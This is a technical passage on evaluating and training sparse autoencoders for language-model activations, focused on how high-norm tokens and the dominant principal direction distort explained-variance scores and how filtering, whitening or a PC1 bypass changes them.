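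Restoring the spike at a later layer does not always repair the damage from removing it. Delisle and Tan removed the PC1 part from the output of one early feed-forward block, then restored the original PC1 coefficient at the middle layer where they train their SAEs. In Llama-3.1-8B, removal at layer 1 raised the loss from 2.60 to 10.91, and restoration at layer 16 lowered it only to 10.82. In Qwen-2.5-7B, removal at layer 3 raised the loss from 2.58 to 10.11, and restoration at layer 14 did not lower it. Removing a random direction at the same blocks had no effect. The layers in between evidently depend on the spike, and restoring it later does not correct what they computed without it.

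### Using a filtered SAE inside the model

The practical rule follows from these results. An SAE that never saw certain positions in training should not replace the activations at those positions. The model's own activation should stay in place there:

$$\tilde{x}_i = \begin{cases} \hat{x}_i & \text{if the training rule kept token } i \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\tilde{x}_i$ is the vector that the rest of the model receives. The rule for choosing tokens has to match the one used in training, including the multiple and the median norm. With SAEs at several layers at once, the high-norm tokens should keep their original activations at every one of those layers, because restoring the spike at a later layer may be too late.

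When an SAE leaves the activations at high-norm tokens unchanged, the increase in the language model's loss from splicing in the SAE reflects both its reconstructions and those unchanged activations. This is the right measure for someone who will use the SAE this way, but comparing it with a standard SAE still requires replacing the activations at every position.

Leaving activations in place also lets information bypass the SAE. In GPT-2, 1.4% of tokens keep their full 768-number activations, which averages about 11 numbers per token on top of the SAE's 64 active features. In Qwen-2.5-7B the average is 67, so more numbers go around the SAE than through it. Most of the bypassed activations are nearly the same vector, so they carry less information than these counts suggest, but a PC1 bypass passes only one number per token.

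Training software does not necessarily leave high-norm tokens out. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the SAELens library, does not drop BOS or high-norm tokens in its sample runs. Its example for preparing GPT-2 text puts a BOS token at the start of each 128-token piece, so an SAE trained on that text would see a high-norm token in at least one of every 128 positions, or about 0.8%. The guide refers readers to the library's configuration classes for the full list of options. According to the guide, every SAE trained with the library and published on Hugging Face comes with a file of its training settings. That file is the first place to check what a downloaded SAE was trained on.

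*Support seqpos slicing*, a draft code change to SAELens by callummcdougall, lets users restrict training to a chosen range of token positions. This can exclude the first token, but not the spikes that some models produce later in a text. The change affects only the run's configuration and the file that supplies the activations, so users who insert the SAE into the model would have to preserve the original activations at the excluded positions themselves. The toolkit from the research group OpenMOSS is more general and can filter out unwanted tokens in a step between the language model and the SAE.

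Either kind of filter will lower the variance explained that the software logs during training, just as excluding the tokens from an evaluation does, so this drop is not a reason to turn the filter off.

Filtering out all special tokens requires more care in chat models, where these tokens mark who is speaking and when a turn ends. *Breaking the Block*, a study of SAEs for instruction-tuned models, found that editing special-token activations through an SAE can improve the generated text. An SAE trained without those tokens would be poorly suited to such edits. A norm cut-off is safer for these models because it keeps special tokens whose activations have ordinary norms.

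## Reweighting tokens or removing the dominant direction

Researchers can keep high-norm tokens in training but change how much each token or direction counts in the squared error. This changes what a reported FVU means.

### Scaling every activation to unit length

Per-token normalisation subtracts a mean from each activation and divides the result by its own length $n_i$, so the SAE receives only unit vectors $y_i$. Multiplying the SAE's output $\hat{y}_i$ by the saved length restores the original scale. The error in original units is therefore $n_i$ times the error on the unit vector, and the training loss is

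$$\sum_i \lVert y_i - \hat{y}_i \rVert^2 = \sum_i \frac{\lVert x_i - \hat{x}_i \rVert^2}{n_i^2}$$

Each token's squared error is divided by the token's squared length. GPT-2's high-norm tokens lie about 40 times as far from the mean as ordinary ones, so an error of a given size counts about 1/1,600 as much on a high-norm token as on an ordinary one.

An evaluator can use the same weighting to score an existing SAE without retraining, by dividing each token's squared error by its squared distance from the mean and averaging the results. In the earlier toy example, with 99 ordinary tokens and one high-norm token, total FVU was 0.002, 0.012 or 0.99 depending on the error on the high-norm token. The average of the per-token ratios is 0.198, 0.198 or 0.208, close to the ordinary tokens' 0.20 in all three cases. But even a complete failure on the high-norm token adds only 0.01 to this average,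 so it is easy to miss.

The mean should be computed from the ordinary tokens. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the overall mean is so far from the ordinary tokens that dividing their errors by their distance from it would make the errors look about 18 times smaller.

OpenAI used per-token normalisation for the GPT-2 and GPT-4 SAEs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. This subtracts the mean of each activation vector's own entries, rather than the dataset mean, and then scales the vector to unit length. Both the training loss and the reported errors use the scaled vectors. GPT-2 does nearly the same to the residual stream before each layer, so the scaled vectors are close to what the next layer receives. The OpenAI team believes one of the main effects is to give first token positions less weight.

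The choice of units strongly affects FVU. Delisle and Tan evaluated the same OpenAI SAE for GPT-2 in original and normalised units. Content FVU was 10.9 times total FVU in the original units but only 1.03 times in the normalised units. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 well, these ratios imply that PC1 accounts for about 91% and 3% of the variance, respectively. A total FVU in normalised units is therefore close to a content FVU and is not comparable with a total FVU in original units.

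The choice of units can also change the size of the gap between two SAEs. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, compared SAEs for two copies of GPT-2. One copy had extra training on ordinary text, and the other had extra training against small adversarial changes to its input embeddings. The second copy's SAE had 2.7% lower error in original units and 12% lower loss in normalised units. Either per-token scaling or a separate fixed scale for each model could cause this difference.

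Training on unit vectors made little difference in Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B SAEs. Content FVU in original units went from 0.137 to 0.138 in GPT-2 and stayed at 0.22 in Pythia. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the version that also subtracts the average entry did much worse. Content FVU rose from 0.323 to 0.474, and the language model's loss on the reconstructions rose from 2.50 to 2.66 nats.

The weighting probably explains the result for Qwen. Its high-norm tokens are about 15,000 units from the mean, as estimated from the published figures. An error of 0.1% of such a token's squared length barely affects the normalised loss, but in original units it is about 50 times the average squared distance of an ordinary token from the ordinary mean. When high-norm tokens are this extreme, low error in original units requires very small relative errors on them, which per-token normalisation does little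 to encourage.

A reconstruction with a small relative error can still hurt the language model's predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that first positions in GPT-2 had by far the lowest relative error. But at layers where those positions have large norms, replacing activations with reconstructions hurt predictions more there than at other positions.

### A single scale for the whole dataset

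"Normalisation" can also mean multiplying all activations by one constant $c$, often chosen to make the average squared length equal to 1. This multiplies every squared error and squared distance by $c^2$. MSE changes, but FVU and each token's share of the loss do not, so high-norm tokens dominate as much as before.

The constant $c$ still matters for SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature activations. The penalty is proportional to $c$ and the squared error to $c^2$, so changing $c$ changes the balance between them. High-norm tokens largely determine the average squared length. In Qwen-2.5-7B, setting that average to 1 would leave ordinary tokens with a variance of about 0.001. A penalty tuned on a model without spikes could then suppress much of what distinguishes ordinary tokens from one another.

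### Whitening

Whitening rescales directions instead of tokens. It expresses each activation in terms of the principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation:

$$y_j = \frac{v_j \cdot (x - \mu)}{\sqrt{\lambda_j + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation, $v_j$ is the $j$-th principal component, $\lambda_j$ is the variance along it, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps noise in directions with almost no variance from being amplified. If the SAE's loss is the squared error on $y$, the squared error along component $j$ has a weight of $1/(\lambda_j + \epsilon)$, so PC1, which has the most variance, has the least weight.

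Delisle and Tan trained whitened SAEs with 64 active features per token, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.01% of PC1's variance, and reversed the transform before scoring. The table gives averages over all tokens and three training seeds. The loss is the language model's next-token loss, in nats, when the model runs on the reconstructions.

| Model | Total FVU, standard | Total FVU, whitened | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, whitened | Loss, standard | Loss, whitened |
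|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.0043 | 0.0049 | 0.137 | 0.134 | 4.114 | 4.136 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.0091 | 0.0095 | 0.221 | 0.218 | 3.196 | 3.202 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.00040 | 0.00096 | 0.323 | 0.196 | 2.505 | 2.465 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0440 | 0.0491 | 0.198 | 0.200 | 3.042 | 3.041 |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, whitening cut content FVU by 39% overall and by 18% on tokens below the norm cut-off, but it made total FVU 2.4 times higher. Total FVU rose because the whitened SAE reconstructs PC1 less exactly, and about three quarters of its total error lies along PC1. That error is still less than 0.1% of the variance, and the language model's loss was 0.04 nats lower than with the standard SAE. Choosing by total FVU would therefore favor the standard SAE, even though it was worse on both content FVU and language model loss.

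Most of Qwen's gain probably comes from shrinking PC1, not from equalising the other directions. The other 3,583 directions together account for only about 0.11% of the variance, so at most 11 of them can have more variance than $\epsilon$. The rest are all divided by close to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so their relative sizes barely change.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs to read and reconstruct whitened activations, but reversed the whitening before computing the loss. Errors therefore kept their original weights, and any high-norm tokens would still have dominated the loss. They trained on 500 million tokens from Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and tested both TopK SAEs and ReLU SAEs, which use an L1 penalty to keep features sparse. The table averages over both models and several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

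| Measure (higher is better) | ReLU, standard | ReLU, whitened | TopK, standard | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Score for preserving the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Accuracy of classifiers using one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
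| Targeted removal of one class | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The classifiers improved for both kinds of SAE. The last two measures, which test whether deleting a few features removes one concept without disturbing others, improved clearly only for ReLU SAEs. Reconstruction got worse in both. For TopK SAEs, the prediction score's shortfall from a perfect score tripled, from 0.010 to 0.032, although the drop in the score itself looks small. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives equal importance to directions that may contain only noise. They tested only one middle layer in each of two small models, and their total score for variance explained does not show how whitening affected content error.

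### Bypassing PC1

A PC1 bypass takes the dominant direction away from the SAE and leaves every other direction as it was. The first step is to compute the mean activation $\mu$ and the unit vector $v_1$ along PC1 from training data. For each activation, one number $c$ then records the PC1 part, and the SAE trains on the remainder:

$$c = v_1 \cdot (x - \mu), \qquad x_\perp = x - \mu - c\,v_1$$

When the reconstruction has to go back into the language model, the PC1 part and the mean return:

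$$\hat{x} = \mu + c\,v_1 + \text{SAE}(x_\perp)$$

The language model therefore still receives the spikes it depends on. The next table shows Delisle and Tan's results with 64 active features per token. Splice cost is the increase in the language model's loss, in nats, measured with one training seed and 256 texts per model.

| Model | Content FVU, standard | Content FVU, bypass | Reduction | Splice cost, standard | Splice cost, bypass | Reduction |
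|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.330 | 0.218 | 33.9% | 0.115 | 0.065 | 43.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.255 | 0.243 | 4.9% | 0.089 | 0.086 | 3.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 2.2% | 0.081 | 0.074 | 8.3% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.284 | 0.278 | 1.9% | 0.238 | 0.213 | 10.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.227 | 0.223 | 1.6% | 0.108 | 0.097 | 10.4% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.149 | 0.147 | 1.4% | 0.159 | 0.147 | 7.8% |
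| Gemma-2-2B | 0.208 | 0.206 | 1.2% | 0.089 | 0.084 | 4.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.9% | 0.176 | 0.175 | 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.8% | 0.080 | 0.078 | 2.8% |

In Qwen-2.5-7B, error on ordinary tokens fell by 15%, but total variance explained, the metric usually reported, rose only from 99.963% to 99.976%. Error on ordinary tokens fell by only 2% in GPT-2 and 1% in Pythia-1.4B.

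A bypass SAE with 64 active features stores 65 numbers per token, because it also needs the PC1 coefficient $c$. To remove this advantage, Delisle and Tan retrained the SAEs for four models with 63 active features plus $c$. The SAEs kept 75% of their improvement in content FVU on GPT-2, 80% on Pythia-1.4B, 68% on Gemma-2-2B and 99% on Qwen-2.5-7B. The extra number therefore accounts for between a fifth and a third of the small gains on the first three models, but almost none of the gain on Qwen.

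The splice results are less certain for GPT-2. In a separate comparison with three seeds and 64 texts, its loss was 4.114 nats with both the standard and the bypass SAE, and 4.116 with the 63-feature version, so the 8% reduction in the table may be specific to one seed or set of texts. The gains for Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B appeared in both comparisons.

Bypass and whitening gave similar results in Qwen when both used 64 numbers per token. Content FVU was 0.202 with bypass and 0.196 with whitening, and the language model's loss was 2.465 nats with both. Bypass also lowered total FVU, from 0.00040 to 0.00025, because it copies the PC1 part instead of approximating it.

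Bypass helped more with crosscoders, which use one dictionary to reconstruct two activation vectors, such as the same token's vectors at two layers. On four pairs of Pythia-1.4B activations, it cut content FVU by 21% to 31%, compared with 1.6% for an ordinary SAE on that model. These crosscoders all scaled each dataset by a constant, which again did not reduce the dominance of PC1.

### Many feature sets rebuild the same direction

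The standard objective has no unique answer for how to represent a spike. Suppose an activation is $a\,v$, a spike of length $a$ along a unit vector $v$. One feature pointing along $v$ can rebuild it exactly, but so can two tilted ones. Take any unit vector $u$ perpendicular to $v$ and any angle $\theta$ between 0° and 90°:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

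If both features have the activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is exactly $a\,v$:

$$\frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a\,v$$

Every choice of $u$ and $\theta$ gives zero error. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but doesn't penalise large activations, so its loss is the same for all of these solutions. Training from different random starts can therefore produce different sets of features. At $\theta = 60°$, if one SAE uses $u$ and another uses a vector perpendicular to both $u$ and $v$, their features have a cosine similarity of only 0.25.

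Ranking features by how much the loss rises when each one is set to zero can also make these features seem far more important than they are. Removing one of the two tilted features breaks the cancellation and leaves a squared error of $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$. At 60° this equals $a^2$, the same error as losing the whole spike. At 80° it is 8.3 times $a^2$, and nearly all of it lies outside the spike's direction.

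Delisle and Tan found this pattern in real SAEs. They counted a feature as shared if another SAE, trained from a different random start, had a feature with cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 expected for 50 random features. The table gives the percentage of features with a match. In the fourth column, the ranking excludes every feature whose squared cosine with PC1 is at least 0.01.

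| Model | All features | Top 50, standard | Top 50, PC1-aligned features skipped | Top 50, bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |

To test whether broken cancellation explains the large importance scores, they removed only the part of each top-50 feature's contribution that lies outside PC1, which left the SAE's reconstruction of PC1 unchanged. This removal still produced 98% of the summed rise in loss in GPT-2, 92% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 71% in Llama-3.1-8B.

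Setting a feature to zero is also an unusually harsh test. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced each nonzero activation with another nonzero value from the same feature, 83% of the top 50 features in standard GPT-2 SAEs had a match, but only 27.5% did in Pythia-1.4B. The ranking method therefore explains much of the problem in some models but not in others.

A small L1 penalty makes the choice of features much more consistent. The two tilted features need a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$, while a single aligned feature needs only $a$, so the penalty is smallest when the feature points along the spike. Adding $0.3 \sum_j z_j$ to the TopK loss in GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and content FVU stayed at 0.139. The features did not all collapse into one, since the number with an intermediate alignment to PC1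 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE. The share of these intermediate features with a match rose from 3% to 72%.

The penalty strength needs to be tested for each setup. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited gradient size, the same penalty of 0.3 left an average of 0.05 active features per token and a content FVU of 1.00, no better than predicting a constant. In Pythia-1.4B, penalties between 0.1 and 0.3 raised the share of matched features to 94% and barely increased content FVU, but a penalty of 10 more than doubled content FVU.

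For an existing SAE, leaving the PC1-aligned features out of the importance ranking is simpler than retraining. It excludes only 0.7% to 3.9% of the active dictionary and does not change any reconstruction score. It can also make edits to top-ranked features more effective. Delisle and Tan edited five such features to make a model switch between "is" and "are". With the standard ranking, this never succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Skipping the PC1-aligned features raised the success rates to 9%, 32% and 4%, and bypass raised them to 7%, 38% and 2%. In Gemma-2-2B, the rate was about 64% with all three methods.

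### Limits of the evidence for the bypass

The benefit depends strongly on how dominant PC1 is. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 accounts for 69% to 78% of the variance, the bypass reduced content FVU by about 1%, and the top features already matched well. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where PC1 accounts for only 11%, the share of the top 50 features with a match fell from 96% to 92% with the bypass. Removing more components doesn't help much. In Pythia-160M, removing PC1 alone raised this share from 4% to 86%, and removing the first 50 components raised it to 84%.

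A high PC1 share does not guarantee a large gain. In DINOv2-base, where PC1 holds 96% of the variance, the bypass lowered content FVU only from 0.343 to 0.333, and the share of all features with a match in another SAE fell from 29% to 17%.

Better reconstruction has also barely improved accuracy on ordinary classification tasks. Delisle and Tan trained classifiers on 20 features for four tasks, such as judging the sentiment of reviews. Average accuracy across the tasks changed by −0.3 to +1.0 percentage points, depending on the model.

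Explanation scores changed more, but didn't always improve. One language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and another used it to predict whether the feature would be active on new text. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the 100 most important features, bypass raised the score from 0.47 to 0.73 in GPT-2 and from 0.52 to 0.72 in Qwen-2.5-7B, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping the two language models' roles gave smaller gains in GPT-2 and Qwen and the same fall in Llama. Llama's PC1-aligned features activate almost only at the BOS token, which makes them easy to describe. Bypass probably replaced these features in the top 100 with ones that are harder to describe, so the fall may not mean that the remaining features are less interpretable.

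Nearly all the evidence for PC1 bypass comes from one group, whose language-model SAEs had 2,048 to 32,768 features and were trained on five million tokens of Wikipedia text. In comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4 SAE had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens. Doubling the GPT-2 dictionary left the number of features that split PC1 between them at about 64, so the problem doesn't seem to come from a shortage of features, but the doubled dictionary is still far smaller than those of the largest SAEs.

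Other groups have seen some of the same behaviour. X. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), whom Delisle and Tan cite, found pairs of features with opposite directions along PC1 in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that a feature for the first token position in its normalised GPT-2 SAEs always seemed to come with an opposite one. The OpenAI team suspected that optimisation had failed and the second feature was cancelling unwanted activity in the first. These observations support the idea that SAEs use several cancelling features for one dominant direction, but they don't show whether bypassing that direction helps. Delisle and Tan have published their code and SAEs, so other groups can test the bypass on larger dictionaries and more varied text.

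## Comparing published scores and reporting new ones

Most people who work with SAEs download them and use published scores to help choose among them. Scores for the main public suites exclude different tokens and sometimes use different formulas, so two scores with the same name can measure different things.

### What the public suites leave out

*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. It excluded BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from both the training activations and the scores, which cover 2,048 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Because it excluded tokens by type rather than by norm, a high-norm activation on an ordinary word would remain in both.

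Their main score is splice cost. The average loss excludes the masked tokens, but the description of the metrics doesn't specify whether the SAE's output replaced the activations at those tokens. An SAE trained without high-norm tokens can badly damage the model's predictions if its output replaces the activations there, so two people who "mask special tokens" could get very different splice costs from the same SAE.

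In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) largely kept this training method for the newer Gemma 3 models and masked the same tokens when computing their scores. According to Delisle and Tan, Llama Scope, a suite of sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, also excludes start, end and padding tokens.

The Qwen Team (2026) filtered activations by norm instead when training *Qwen-Scope*, a set of SAEs for every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 50 or 100 active features per token. To stabilise training, they removed activations with extremely large norms, which they found mostly in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B and especially at the first token. They don't give the cut-off, so an outside evaluator has to guess which tokens the SAEs were trained on.

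### The 99% scores of the early GPT-2 SAEs

*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) presents 12 SAEs with about 25,000 features each. They explained 99.15% of the variance at layer 0, 98.07% at layer 2, 93.08% at layer 7 and 91.12% at layer 10. High-norm tokens probably didn't cause these high scores, though the scores resemble the inflated ones that such tokens produce.

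Bloom's layer 0 is the input to the first block, where each vector depends only on the token and its position. A dictionary of this size can easily reconstruct these vectors, and no block has yet written a spike. The score then falls through the middle layers, even though first-token spikes there should have raised a pooled score.

Bloom doesn't mention excluding any tokens or say whether the score included the first position. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 SAE, which reads the residual stream at the same point as Bloom's layer 7 SAE, had only 3,072 features and explained 99.56% of the variance with first positions included. Bloom's explained 93% with eight times as many features, which suggests that the two scores were not computed the same way.

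Bloom used 128-token texts. Delisle and Tan's figures imply that the first tokens of such texts would put about 95% of the variance on PC1, a dominance factor of about 18. If Bloom's total FVU of 0.069 pooled all tokens and the SAE reconstructed the first-token spikes well, the content FVU would be about 1.3, which is worse than predicting the mean. That is hard to reconcile with a loss increase of only 0.15 nats when the SAE's reconstructions are spliced into the model. So either the score excluded first positions, the SAE reconstructed them badly, or the formula kept them from dominating.

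The formula is the most likely explanation. A commenter who checked Bloom's code quoted an expression that sums the squares separately for each token's vector, which suggests that the code computed a ratio for each token and then averaged the ratios. (The commenter objected that the code did not subtract the mean before summing, but Bloom recalculated with the mean subtracted and got very similar results.) In such an average, the first token of a 128-token text has a weight of 1/128. The post doesn't say whether the average included first tokens, but unless the SAE did worse on them than predicting the mean, including them would change the variance explained by less than one percentage point.

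Text length mattered much more. The same commenter tried to reproduce Bloom's splice results and got far higher losses. Logan Riggs, another researcher, traced the difference to text length. Bloom had trained and tested the SAEs on 128 tokens, and they did much worse beyond that. The commenter's own SAEs for Pythia-70M did not degrade in this way. Another reader suspected that the cause was GPT-2's learned position embeddings, which give each position its own vector. A norm cut-off would not reveal this problem, so it helps to report the splice loss both at the training length and on longer texts, as the commenter suggested.

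### Three formulas for explained variance

The usual FVU pools all tokens, and another version averages per-token ratios. Some researchers compute a ratio for each dimension of the vector and average over dimensions. This limits the distortion from massive activations, because a spike in two of 4,096 dimensions affects only two of the 4,096 ratios, but the result depends on the choice of axes.

SAELens, the library that Bloom later developed, and *SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight evaluations run on more than 200 SAEs, have both reported the per-token version as "explained variance". Users noticed this and discussed adding the pooled version, so two releases of the same tool may give different scores. The toy example with 99 ordinary tokens and one high-norm token can show which version a tool uses. With a squared error of 100 on the high-norm token, a tool that pools should return an FVU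 of 0.002, and one that averages per-token ratios should return 0.198.

Readers also can't tell which tokens were scored from the tool's name alone. SAE Bench's *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders* explains that each evaluation keeps its settings in a configuration file with recommended defaults. SAELens has settings for text length, normalisation and whether to prepend a BOS token. Anyone who publishes a score from either tool should include the settings and version.

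MSE has a similar problem. In the discussion of Bloom's SAEs, Bloom and the commenter found that they had both averaged the squared error over the vector's dimensions instead of summing it, which made GPT-2's MSE 768 times smaller. Bloom had also divided the error by a measure of the activations' spread.

SAEBench's other scores do not depend on reconstruction error, but some have other faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested SAEBench's metrics for noise, agreement with a known ground truth and ability to tell better SAEs from worse ones. Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation each failed more than one of these tests, and Chanin advises against using them. These appear to be the two removal measures on which Saraswatula and Klindt's whitened ReLU SAEs improved most, so the single-feature classifier results are better evidence for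 whitening.

### The same suites under one procedure

Delisle and Tan re-evaluated the public suites on 128-token WikiText texts, using the pooled formula. They followed the token rules of Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, and scored OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs in the normalised units OpenAI used to train them. The table gives the ratio of content FVU to total FVU. A ratio of 1 means PC1 has no effect on the score. The ranges, and the median for filtered Qwen Scope, come from their individual results.

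| Suite | SAEs | Median ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 6 | 1.02 | 1.02–1.06 |
| OpenAI GPT-2 | 2 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 24 | 1.05 | 1.04–1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 12 | 2.10 | 1.35–2.20 |
| Qwen Scope, all tokens | 6 | 98.8 | 4.0–220 |
| Qwen Scope, norms above 5 times the median dropped | 6 | 1.03 | 1.03–1.09 |

Medians hide the layers where a suite's rule works poorly. Most Gemma Scope SAEs have a ratio near 1.05, but all four at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B have a ratio of 1.56, so PC1 still holds at least 36% of the variance there even after removing the special tokens.

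In Gemma-3-1B, the model that Delisle and Tan used for Gemma Scope 2, PC1 still explains more than half of the variance at layers 7 and 13 under the same masking rule. High-norm tokens may remain at other positions, or ordinary tokens may vary a lot along one direction. The variance ratio alone can't distinguish these explanations, but plotting the norms would.

Delisle and Tan also give a median ratio of 1.49 for Pythia, which matches their result for the released Pythia-160M SAE on 2,049-token texts. The same SAE has a ratio of 8.1 on 128-token texts, the length they used for the other suites, so the 1.49 should not be compared with the other suites' ratios.

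### Dropping 0.8% of tokens from Qwen Scope

Because the Qwen Team gives no cut-off, Delisle and Tan tried dropping tokens with norms above 5, 10 and 20 times the median. They scored six SAEs for Qwen3-8B, each with 65,536 features. In the table, $k$ is the number of active features per token. The filtered scores exclude tokens with norms above 10 times the median, which make up 0.80% of tokens at layer 7 and 0.82% at layers 18 and 30.

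| Layer | $k$ | PC1 share, all tokens | Total FVU, all tokens | Total FVU, filtered | Content FVU, all tokens | Content FVU, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | 99.71% | 1.021 | 0.240 | 178 | 0.247 |
| 7 | 100 | 99.71% | 1.103 | 0.208 | 243 | 0.214 |
| 18 | 50 | 99.10% | 0.225 | 0.329 | 20.8 | 0.337 |
| 18 | 100 | 99.10% | 0.149 | 0.277 | 15.7 | 0.283 |
| 30 | 50 | 74.97% | 0.074 | 0.283 | 0.295 | 0.308 |
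| 30 | 100 | 74.97% | 0.063 | 0.241 | 0.250 | 0.262 |

With $k = 50$, dropping less than 1% of tokens cuts FVU by three quarters at layer 7, raises it by almost half at layer 18 and nearly quadruples it at layer 30. Whether FVU rises or falls depends on how the error on the dropped tokens compares with the error on the rest.

Delisle and Tan don't give an FVU for the dropped tokens, but their figures are enough to estimate it. At layer 18 with $k = 50$, PC1 holds 99.10% of $D$, the total squared distance from the mean, which leaves 0.90% for all other directions. The kept tokens vary little along PC1, so their own variance is at most about 0.92% of $D$. Their FVU is 0.329, so their error is at most 0.30% of $D$. The total error is 22.5% of $D$, so the dropped tokens supply at least 98.6% of it, and their own FVU is between 0.22 and 0.23. Because this is lower than the kept tokens' FVU, dropping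 them raises the reported FVU from 0.225 to 0.329.

The same calculation for layer 7 gives an FVU of about 1.02 on the dropped tokens, which is no better than replacing each one with the mean activation, so leaving them out improves the score. At layer 30, most of the change comes from the filter removing about three quarters of the variance in the denominator, which would raise the FVU from 0.074 to about 0.3 even if the error stayed the same.

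An FVU of 0.22 on a high-norm token is still a large error, nearly half the vector's length. At layer 18 these vectors are more than 20 times the median length, so the error is at least nine times the median length.

The SAEs seem to reconstruct the spikes well at layer 30 and badly at layers 7 and 18, which hints at the missing cut-off. The spikes are 10 to 20 times the median length at layer 30 and more than 20 times at the other two layers. This is only a guess, but the Qwen Team may have used a cut-off near 20 times the median at every layer, which would have removed the spikes at layers 7 and 18 but kept those at layer 30.

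Applying a cut-off of 20 times the median at all three layers would be a similar mistake. The cut-off removes nothing at layer 30, so the scores for $k = 50$ would be 0.240, 0.329 and 0.074. Layer 30 would look by far the easiest to reconstruct, although it is harder than layer 7 on ordinary tokens.

### When a ranking survives

The ratio between content and total FVU depends on PC1's share of the variance, $w_1$, and on the share $e$ of the SAE's squared error that lies along PC1:

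$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}} = \frac{1 - e}{1 - w_1}$$

Two SAEs scored on the same tokens from the same layer have the same $w_1$. If both reconstruct PC1 well, $e$ is close to zero for both and the ratio of content FVU to total FVU is nearly the same, so the two measures rank the SAEs in the same order unless their total FVUs are very close. Delisle and Tan scored four Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, with 16,000 or 64,000 features and an L0 from 38 to 118. All four had a ratio of 1.056. In Gemma-3-1B the ratio varied slightly, from 2.07 to 2.12 at layer 7, so the two measures could rank a pair of SAEs there differently only if their total FVUs were within about 2% of each other.

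The order is much less reliable between layers, because $w_1$ changes. All the SAEs in this table have about 16,000 features.

| Model | Layer | L0 | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21 | 127 | 0.181 | 0.282 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35 | 122 | 0.251 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 13 | 61 | 0.124 | 0.274 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 22 | 62 | 0.200 | 0.273 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 82 | 0.206 | 0.257 |

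Layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B is easier to reconstruct than layer 35 by total FVU but slightly harder by content FVU. In Gemma-3-1B, total FVU is 60% higher at layer 22 than at layer 13, while content FVU is practically equal. Comparisons between models also depend on the metric. Gemma-3-1B at layer 13 has a much lower total FVU than Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 but a slightly higher content FVU, which may be partly due to its lower L0. These scores all exclude BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens already, so the suite's own exclusion rule does not make layers comparable.

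A ranking of SAEs can also be wrong within one layer if the SAEs reconstruct the high-norm tokens badly. The Qwen Scope SAEs with $k = 100$ should reconstruct activations better than those with $k = 50$, since they have the same number of features and can use twice as many per token. The next table gives the reduction in FVU from doubling $k$, calculated from Delisle and Tan's scores.

| Layer | Reduction, all tokens | Reduction, filtered |
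|---|---|---|
| 7 | −8% (FVU rises) | 13% |
| 18 | 34% | 16% |
| 30 | 15% | 15% |

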